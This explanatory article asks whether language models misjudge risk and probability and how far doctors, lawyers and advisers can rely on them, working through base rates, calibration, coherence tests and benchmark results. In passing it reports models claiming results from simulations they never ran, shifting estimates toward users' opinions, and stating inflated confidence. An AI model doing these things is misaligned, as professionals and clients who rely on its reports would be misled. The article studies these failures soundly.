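# Do language models misjudge human risk and probability, and how far can professionals delegate judgement to them?

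## What does it mean to misjudge a risk?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and other licensed professionals now ask them how likely it is that a patient has a blood clot, that a claim will succeed in court, or that a portfolio will lose a fifth of its value before the client retires. The answer often includes advice about what to do.

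Whether such an answer is good depends on what we mean by judging a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk". One is the probability of an unwanted event, and another is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be.

### Four kinds of risk judgement

Estimating a probability is the most familiar task and the easiest to check, because the event eventually happens or it doesn't. Weighing that probability by the severity of the outcome is a separate step. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect should delay the flight even if the engine is probably sound, because a needless delay does far less harm than a crash.

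Choosing between risks also depends on a person's risk attitude. A 1% chance of losing £100,000 and a 50% chance of losing £2,000 have the same expected loss, £1,000, yet many people would pay well over £1,000 to get rid of the 1% chance. Their risk attitude is how much expected gain they give up to avoid uncertainty or, for some people, to seek it. No attitude is correct in itself, but an adviser can act on one that is wrong for a given client.

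People can also misjudge an accurately measured risk because of how it is conveyed. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, writing in Scientific American Mind (2009), describe a 1995 warning from British drug regulators that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of dangerous blood clots by 100%. The figure was accurate, since about 1 woman in 7,000 had a clot on the older pill and 2 in 7,000 on the newer one. But the "100%" frightened many women into stopping the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

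Language models can also be better at one of these tasks than another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, the newest from December 2025, exam questions to answer or decline. A right answer earned one point and declining earned nothing. The researchers announced the penalty for a wrong answer in advance and raised it as high as 100 points. At 100 points, it makes sense to answer only when almost certain. The models still answered nearly every question, and explicitly telling them to base the choice on their stated confidence made almost no difference. Their stated confidence was far too high on the hardest questions, but when the researchers used it in a simple formula to decide which questions to answer, all ten models lost fewer points at high penalties. So a good score for estimating probabilities is weak evidence about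 how a model will act on them.

### A positive test, worked in whole numbers

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people in a group have a disease. That 1% is the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group, before anything is known about the individual case. A test detects 9 of the 10 people who are ill but also wrongly flags 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill, so a positive result means about a 9% chance of illness.

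Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. Write P(ill | positive) for the probability that a person is ill given a positive result. Then:

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) ÷ [P(positive | ill) × P(ill) + P(positive | healthy) × P(healthy)]

= (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99)

= 0.009 ÷ 0.0981, or about 0.092

The numerator, 0.009, corresponds to the 9 ill people who test positive, and the denominator, 0.0981, to all 98 people who test positive. The 90% is the chance that an ill person tests positive, which is easy to mistake for the chance that a person who tests positive is ill.

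Changing only the base rate greatly changes the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same test would detect 90 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the other 900, so a positive result would mean a 53% chance of illness. A specialist and a doctor who runs a screening programme should therefore interpret the same result differently if the disease is more common among the specialist's patients.

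### How people handle base rates

The numbers in the example come from breast cancer screening. In 2007, according to the Scientific American Mind article, Gigerenzer gave them to 160 gynaecologists as percentages, with four possible answers. Sixty per cent of the doctors put the chance of cancer at 81% or 90%. Only 21% chose the best answer (about one in ten), slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. After the doctors learned to convert the percentages into whole-number counts, 87% got it right.

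Psychologists call the error base-rate neglect. In *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026), Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson cite pooled estimates that about 4% of people solve such problems when the figures are given as percentages, and about 24% when they are given as counts. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* found the same pattern among physicians, though they did better, with 10% correct for percentages and 46% for counts. Researchers disagree about why counts help. Some think the mind is better adapted to counts because people experience events one by one. Others think counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which.

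Researchers still disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had overstated it. Koehler interpreted the experiments as showing that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more when they have learned the rates from experience. Koehler also doubted that textbook problems set a fair standard, since real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable and a sensible person may have reason to discount them.

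Later experiments complicate this picture. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a much wider range of problems than the usual rare disease and found neglect there too. But participants either ignored the base rate almost entirely or took almost full account of it, so the average described hardly any of them. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, asked people to guess the mix of red and blue chips in a bag, showed them a few chips, and asked again. Most people almost entirely ignored their first estimate when making the second. They did this less when the experimenters had told them what mix to expect.

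It is therefore too strong to say that people ignore base rates. Many do, but some hardly do, and both the wording of the problem and training make a large difference. Anyone who claims that a language model beats humans at these problems needs to specify which humans, and in what format they saw the numbers.

### Scoring a forecaster

One forecast is little evidence of how good a forecaster is, whether a person or a program. Over many forecasts, we can judge calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the events given an 80% probability should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC. It compares every person who had the event with every person who did not, and is the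 share of these pairs in which the person with the event has the higher estimate, with ties counting as half (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Here are three imaginary forecasters with the same ten patients, two of whom fall ill.

| Forecaster | Estimates for the 2 who fall ill | Estimates for the 8 who stay well | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) | Brier score | ECE |
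|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% each | 20% each | Exact | None (0.50) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% each | 60% each | Poor | Perfect (1.00) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Cat | 40% each | 40% for three, 0% for five | Exact | Good (0.81) | 0.12 | 0 |

Ann gives every patient the base rate. Her estimates are right on average, but they don't help decide whom to examine first. Ben ranks both ill patients above all the healthy ones, but he gives everyone an alarmingly high risk.

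Ben's problem also occurs in real clinical tools. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict heart disease over ten years, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher score overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the better calibrated model.

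The Brier score, introduced in 1950 to check weather forecasts, measures both qualities together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Each of Ben's ill patients contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each healthy one (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The total for his ten patients is 2.90, so his score is 0.29. Ann, who knows nothing about the individual patients, scores 0.16, which is better than Ben's score despite his perfect ranking.

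Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. Forecasts are grouped by stated probability, and ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores language models' forecasts, uses ten groups. Ben gave two patients a 90% chance of falling ill, and both did, so the gap for that group is 0.10. He gave the other eight a 60% chance, and none fell ill, so the gap is 0.60. His ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.50.

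ECE can be misleading. Ann gets a perfect score of zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the result also depends on the number of groups. A model that is always highly confident can also look well calibrated if the questions are so easy that it is nearly always right. When researchers score a model's answers to factual questions, the "event" is that the answer is correct, so the model is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds the share of correct answers.

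### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes how models acquire these probabilities. Developers first train the model to match a large body of writing, then use example responses to teach it to follow instructions. Often they then train it to produce responses that earn a high reward, for instance because people prefer them.

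There are three common ways to get a probability from such a system:

- Read off the internal probabilities of the words in its answer. Many commercial models do not disclose them, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the later stages of training can make them less well calibrated.
- Ask the model to write down a number, such as "70%". Researchers call this verbalised confidence.
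- Put the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 attempts, the score is 0.6, in the example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). This works with any model, at the cost of more computing.

People can easily confuse the probability that a model's next word will be "heads" with the probability that a coin will land heads. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" in all ten attempts and gave that word a probability of almost 1.0. Including the word "fair" in half of the requests made almost no difference. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of about 0.96, although the true probability is one in six.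 Repeating the requests and counting the answers would not have exposed the problem, because the answers all agreed.

Wagner and Abend's explanation is that several quantities influence the probability a model gives an answer. One is how often people write a word, which need not match how often the thing occurs. Models trained on text lean towards green as the colour of a banana, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The probability can also reflect which answer is best. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best single guess is heads on every toss, so a model that has learned to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on heads.

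Similarly, suppose a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The best yes-or-no answer to "Does she have sepsis?" is no, and a good model might give that answer every time, assigning "no" an internal probability near 1. Those answers would not reveal the 30% risk, which may be high enough to justify treatment. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model report it explicitly.

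Asking a model to write a probability at least addresses the right question, but the written number is also generated text and may be poor. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older, openly available models the records of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis and two heart conditions. The internal probabilities lay between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient. The written numbers varied, but they ranked patients no better than chance. Only comparing a particular model's numbers with outcomes can show whether they deserve any weight.

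### What the professional adds

Even a perfect estimate of risk does not settle what to do. ADNEX is a conventional statistical model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Researchers asked clinicians in several countries how high that chance should be before they would choose extensive surgery over a more conservative operation, and the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A woman with a 20% estimate could therefore reasonably have either operation. Van Calster and colleagues, who use this case in their 2024 guidance, note that how much each possible error matters can depend on the patient's characteristics and preferences, and even on the clinician.

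The woman's surgeon, as a licensed professional, owes a duty to her in particular. The surgeon has to find out what she fears most and whether she hopes to have children, and has to notice anything about her that the estimate leaves out. The surgeon is also personally accountable, because the woman can sue or complain to a regulator, which can withdraw the surgeon's licence. Lawyers and financial advisers have comparable duties to their clients. A language model holds no licence, so a professional who acts on its estimate is still accountable for the decision.

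## Do models follow the rules of probability and use base rates?

Probability estimates are coherent if they don't contradict each other. If a solicitor puts the chance of winning a case at 70% and the chance of losing it at 50%, the estimates are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%. Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer.

Three simple rules, applied to a client who is suing a builder:

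- The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. If the client has a 60% chance of winning at trial, the chance of winning at trial and then winning the appeal too is at most 60%. Breaking this rule is the conjunction fallacy.
- The chance that at least one of two things happens can't be lower than the chance of either one. If the contract claim has a 40% chance, the chance that either the contract claim or the negligence claim succeeds is at least 40%. Breaking this rule is the disjunction fallacy.
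- The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. This is complementarity, the rule that the solicitor broke.

### GPT-5 and 553 people

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a task that other psychologists had given to Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person estimated 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or the chance that he would win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 of these people, telling it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. GPT-5 also received the original instructions, which asked for first impressions.

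| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" estimates that broke the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Either" estimates that broke the disjunction rule | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% when adding the two candidates' chances in a state | 25 points | under 0.01 points |
| Average distance from 100% when adding all four possible results in a pair of states | 125 points | 0.1 points |

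People also made more serious errors. In 37% of their conjunction errors, they gave the combined event a higher probability than both of its parts, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's.

GPT-5's training data presumably included the election result, which might have made the task easier. The researchers therefore reran 100 of the sessions with the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. The error rates fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so hindsight doesn't explain the good performance.

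GPT-5 was clearly more coherent than these people, but they were giving quick impressions on a long questionnaire. A professional who wrote the numbers down side by side would presumably do better. GPT-5's errors were mostly small, but it still broke a basic rule in almost one in five of its combined estimates.

### Separate conversations

With each new question, Imannezhad and colleagues also gave GPT-5 its seven most recent questions and answers, as a rough imitation of human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5's estimate of the first candidate's chance in Ohio was available when it estimated the second candidate's. Those answers soon dropped out once the questions about combinations began. This may partly explain why GPT-5 almost never broke complementarity but did commit the other two fallacies. The researchers expected the memory limit to matter little,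 but they didn't test other lengths.

There is some evidence that it matters a lot whether models follow the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for "Dutch books", sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives one team a 60% chance of winning a final and the other team 50%, someone who treated those numbers as fair prices would pay £1.10 for two bets that together return £1.

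When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, they could construct such bets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model. The test covered only 30 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, but a lawyer who asks about liability in one chat and damages in another can't assume that the two estimates are consistent.

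### Do the parts add up to the whole?

The law of total probability connects the estimate for a group with the estimates for its subgroups. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 smoke. If 10% of the smokers and 2% of the non-smokers will develop a certain illness, that makes 30 smokers and 14 non-smokers, or 44 patients in all. The risk for the whole practice has to be 4.4%:

(0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 4.4%

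If a model gives those figures for the subgroups but puts the overall risk at 8%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) tested whether several leading models' estimates for subgroups were consistent with their estimates for the whole population. They repeatedly split a population in two, asked for an estimate for each subgroup, and averaged the answers, weighted by subgroup size. The result often differed from the model's direct estimate for the whole population. When models answered as members of particular groups, the weighted average was often closer than the direct estimate to survey-type data from real people. The researchers call this the macro fallacy, and conclude that models have useful knowledge about subgroups that they don't reliably apply to the whole population.

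Results from October 2026 are better, at least for the strongest models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on short sets of records. In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. The newspaper's track record implies a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is:

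(0.258 × 0.114) + (0.742 × 0.374) = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. On average, the direct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the figure implied by their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when an item was a simple calculation with every probability stated. The contradictions grew when the records used words such as "usually", and especially when the claim had several linked parts.

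These models did well in separate conversations, where the models in the Dutch book test had done badly. These models are newer, but the task also differed. Potash put all the evidence in every prompt, so each conversation started from the same records. The questions in the Dutch book test were about future events, and the models had to supply most of the information themselves.

A November 2026 experiment suggests that the second difference matters, because even GPT-6.1 Sol gave inconsistent answers in it. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the populations of 30 census areas around Chicago and, separately, of the smaller areas that make them up. These are counts rather than probabilities, but the parts must still add up to the whole. The typical gap between the sum of the parts and the model's own total was 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for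 xAI's Grok 4.7. Random variation between runs would account for only about 5% or 6%. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, whose gap was 13.4% at the highest setting.

Shah and colleagues traced the gap to how models handle uncertainty. When a model's estimate for an area is uncertain, it gives an answer closer to the typical size for that kind of area, as a good statistician would. But if an area has five parts and the model gives each part roughly the typical size, the sum can easily exceed its estimate for the whole. Conventional statistical formulas that estimated one area at a time had the same problem. A lawyer who asks a model to value a claim as a whole, and then item by item, could plausibly get the same mismatch.

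When a model's estimate for the whole doesn't match the figure built from its estimates for the parts, there doesn't seem to be a general rule for which to believe. Adding up the parts often helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, and in the census study a compromise between the two figures reduced the error. In Potash's study, however, the figure built from the parts was closer to the truth less than half the time for every model. A mismatch is still a useful warning, since answers that strongly contradicted the model's other estimates had about two to five times the error of consistent ones.

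Estimates that don't contradict each other can still be inaccurate. Shah and colleagues also estimated each area's population by multiplying its size by the county's average population density. Those estimates add up exactly, but for the larger areas they were typically wrong by 62%, compared with 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Computing, recalling and noticing

A model's estimates can satisfy all these rules even if the model misuses base rates. Using a base rate well requires identifying that one is needed, recalling or finding the right figure, and doing the calculation. The GPT-5 study didn't test any of these abilities directly, because it only compared GPT-5's estimates with each other.

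**Computing.** Filbry and colleagues tested whether models could revise probabilities using Bayes' rule, with fictional proteins so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They gave each model the starting probabilities of eight protein types, the properties of the available experiments, and the results as they came in. When they answered without reasoning first, all five models strayed far from the correct answers. Three of the five can also run as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and in that mode they came close to the exact answers.

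A harder version required a computer simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly when it could not run one. Models without that ability set up the problem correctly but sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run. Once Gemini could run code, it performed as well as the ideal calculation. So a reasoning model can probably be trusted with the arithmetic of a positive screening test if the user supplies the figures. For anything more complicated, the user should check that the model actually ran the calculation.

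**Recalling base rates.** The census study is a reasonable test of recall because the correct figures are public. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not reproduce the published figure for any of the 30 larger areas, and did so for only one of the 89 smaller ones, so they were estimating. Their typical errors for the larger areas, 15% and 17%, are respectable for guesswork, but an adviser who needs a base rate would do better to look it up or give the model access to the source. Disease rates and litigation outcomes may be easier or harder to recall than the population of a Chicago suburb.

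The evidence is thinnest on whether models notice base rates. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the patient histories and image captions from 322 quiz cases in the journal *Radiology* and asked for three possible diagnoses. With no context, the model's list included the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the researchers told it that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely than usual, and fell to 59.9% when they told it that the patients had come to a primary care clinic.

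In one case the correct diagnosis was a glomus tumour of the breast, which is rare. Claude listed this diagnosis first when given no context, but in the primary care version it suggested angiolipoma, fibroadenoma and breast cancer instead.

That drop isn't really a reasoning error, because common conditions would have been the better guess if the patients had come from a primary care clinic. The model moved in the right direction both times, but we can't tell whether it moved far enough, because the researchers described the base rates only in words. Still, Claude did better when told about the quiz, which suggests that it hadn't fully allowed for how unusual the cases were. A doctor may therefore get a worse list by leaving out where a patient was seen, and a still worse one by describing the setting wrongly. The researchers tested a single model from 2024 and ran each prompt only once.

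Potash's study contains one clear example from a newer model. A question asked what share of 300 batteries would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, which was the share among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those came from the production line whose slowly charged batteries lasted better, so the figure was too high. The right answer was 60.5%, and DeepSeek correctly gave every number needed to work it out when Potash asked for them separately. It could do the calculation but didn't use it to answer this question. This was one error on one question, and most of the models didn't make it.

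Tests that ask directly for a probability may miss this kind of failure. Mondal et al. (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, examined how models use the same information when completing a text. The completions often departed from the known probabilities, and irrelevant details, such as earlier independent events, influenced them. A model that calculates a risk correctly on request might therefore still draft a client letter that doesn't reflect it.

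### When the base rate is a stereotype

Some base rates are accurate but socially awkward to use. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) adapts an earlier study of people to test GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The researchers asked the models how likely it was that the man was the doctor, then revealed that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so they could calculate the correct answer under Bayes' rule.

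Both models came close to that answer, about as close as people had. But the test was easy because in at least 99% of trials the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, whoever operated must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The order of the questions also mattered. Claude was 100% sure who the doctor was in all 210 sessions when the question about surgery rates came first, but its typical answer was 95% when that question came last.

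More surprisingly, when asked to rate the competence and morality of an imaginary person who had reasoned in the same way, the models condemned that person. They did so more strongly than people in the earlier study, who had often condemned such a person as sexist. Vitali and Banaji, whose five experiments included over 5,000 trials, call this Bayesian hypocrisy.

"Hypocrisy" may be slightly unfair, because it is consistent to accept that most surgeons are men and to object when someone assumes that a particular surgeon is a man. The ratings of competence are harder to defend, because the person's reasoning was statistically sound. If a firm used such a model to review its staff's work, the model might mark down a correct use of base rates wherever sex or another sensitive characteristic was involved. Both models are old (the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet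 from February 2025), so the result needs repeating on current models before anyone relies on it.

### When the user has already given an opinion

Professionals often give a model their own opinion before asking for its estimate. Language models tend to agree too readily with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion can also be evidence. If an experienced consultant suspects sepsis, for example, that should raise anyone's estimate of the probability of sepsis.

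*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked each question in three versions. The first contained no opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name believed a certain outcome would occur, and in the third the user believed it. Neither the named person nor the user had any stated expertise, so a model has little reason to give the user's belief more weight. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it would be acceptable in a particular country.

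The table converts the average shifts into percentages, for an estimate that started at 50%.

| Model | No opinion | Named person's opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 50% | 49% | 76% |

Llama, a very small model, was extremely sycophantic. The two commercial models were only slightly so, and most of GPT-4o-mini's shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion.

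Those two models' estimates also departed from Bayes' rule, which was a bigger problem. Atwell and colleagues asked each model for the other probabilities the rule requires and calculated what its final estimate should have been. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap was about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A user's opinion in the same direction as the evidence usually made the error larger if the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and smaller, though only by accident, if it had underreacted.

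None of the questions came from medicine or law, and none of the models was among the strongest of its time. But a professional can easily check for the effect by asking for the estimate in a new conversation without mentioning any view, preferably more than once because the answers will also vary by chance.

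## When a model states its confidence, how often is it right?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with their accuracy on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

On individual question sets, a model's confidence can be too high or too low by much more than that gap of nine percentage points. The table shows four of the models on three of the question sets: logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, reading questions from a college admission test, and science trivia. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the average confidence.

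| Model | Logic puzzles | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% right, 86% confident | 93% right, 79% confident | 97% right, 92% confident |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% right, 71% confident | 99% right, 83% confident | 97% right, 92% confident |
| OpenAI o3 | 97% right, 82% confident | 98% right, 76% confident | 98% right, 83% confident |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% right, 98% confident | 99% right, 93% confident | 98% right, 95% confident |

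GPT-4o solved about a third of the logic puzzles and o3 solved nearly all, but GPT-4o stated slightly higher confidence. Someone choosing between their answers by stated confidence would have picked the less accurate model.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The models were generally too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977.

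The simplest explanation is statistical. Suppose a model can't tell hard questions from easy ones and states 80% confidence for all of them. If it gets 60% of the hard half and 100% of the easy half right, its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but it is 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. A real model can partly tell the two apart, so its confidence falls on hard questions, but by less than its accuracy does, which produces a milder form of the same pattern.

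Michael and colleagues think this accounts for part of the overconfidence they found. They add that a model can lack relevant information without any sign that something is missing. A solicitor who has never heard of a recent appeal ruling has the same problem.

A model's average overconfidence therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the test researchers chose. The nine-point gap may not hold for a law firm's questions. It could be much wider if professionals mostly consult a model about their difficult cases.

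### Guessing an age at death

A question's difficulty is hard to measure, because a question that is easy for a person may be hard for a model. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, a task whose difficulty they could calculate exactly. They told the model that an American man or woman had lived to at least a certain age, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

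The true chance that a guess is right comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the probability that a person who reaches a given age will die at that age. Suppose, using invented figures, that of 1,000 women who reach 90, 20% die at 90 (200 women), 25% of the remaining 800 die at 91 (200), and 30% of the remaining 600 die at 92 (180). A model that guesses 91, give or take a year, is right for 580 of the 1,000 women, so the true chance is 58%. If it states 80% confidence, it is overconfident by 22 percentage points.

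In general, write q(i) for the chance of dying at age i after reaching it, and S(i) for the chance of surviving from the starting age to age i. For a guess of k with a margin of r years:

True chance = the sum of S(i) × q(i) over every age i from k − r to k + r

= (1 × 0.20) + (0.8 × 0.25) + (0.6 × 0.30) = 0.58 in the example

With this method, researchers don't have to wait for anyone to die, and lucky guesses don't improve the score. The task also resembles questions professionals face. A financial adviser, for example, needs a realistic estimate of how long a client's savings may have to last and how uncertain that estimate is.

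The models showed a very clear hard-easy effect: they were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the ordinary chat models, mainly because they were less confident. Their accuracy was similar, averaging 54.2% for the five reasoning models and 52.8% for the six chat models, compared with 56.8% for a perfect guesser. Stated confidence averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. The average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. In the most extreme case,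 Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost one point for every point of added difficulty, because its stated confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder.

Some of the chat models were also older or much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. And some of the reasoning models seemed to have memorised the life tables. The researchers used another model to check the answers for specific actuarial figures, and it found strong signs of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs. On the 692 questions where it showed none, its ECE was still only 0.037, so good calibration on this task doesn't require memorised tables.

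The chat models also rounded their confidence to a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. A chat model's "85%" may therefore be a rough expression of confidence more than a precise estimate.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter required precise arithmetic, and another asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability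 each time.

Each question had four options, so someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% is right a quarter of the time. The expected Brier score of this guesser is:

(0.25 × 0.75²) + (0.75 × 0.25²) = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875

The best models scored 0.103 and the worst scored 0.367, where lower is better. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and stating confidence equal to chance.

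This comparison is harsher than it looks, though, because Brier scores are better when results are predictable, and a random guesser's results are fairly predictable because most of the guesses are wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. A fairer benchmark is the score each model would have earned by stating its own overall accuracy every time. The last column of the table gives this score, which is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones.

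| | Right answers | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
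| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this measure, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat informative, even though both models scored worse than the random guesser. The confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 added no information, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was misleading. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and many of the confident answers were wrong. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

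On the unknowable questions, the stronger models made the opposite error. They tended to state 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right far more often than that. Perhaps they picked up clues from the wording or from which option seemed most natural. The mistake is fairly harmless, since a user who sees 25% will look elsewhere. But it suggests that the models used "25%" partly as a stock phrase for "I don't know" and not as an estimate of their chance of being right.

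The human result needs caution because it comes from one volunteer, who took the test once, with internet access and a minute for each question. The two leading models beat this person by 0.002, which is less than the models' scores varied between runs. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative in the table, as the gap between the last two columns shows. It is unknown whether a typical doctor or lawyer would do as well.

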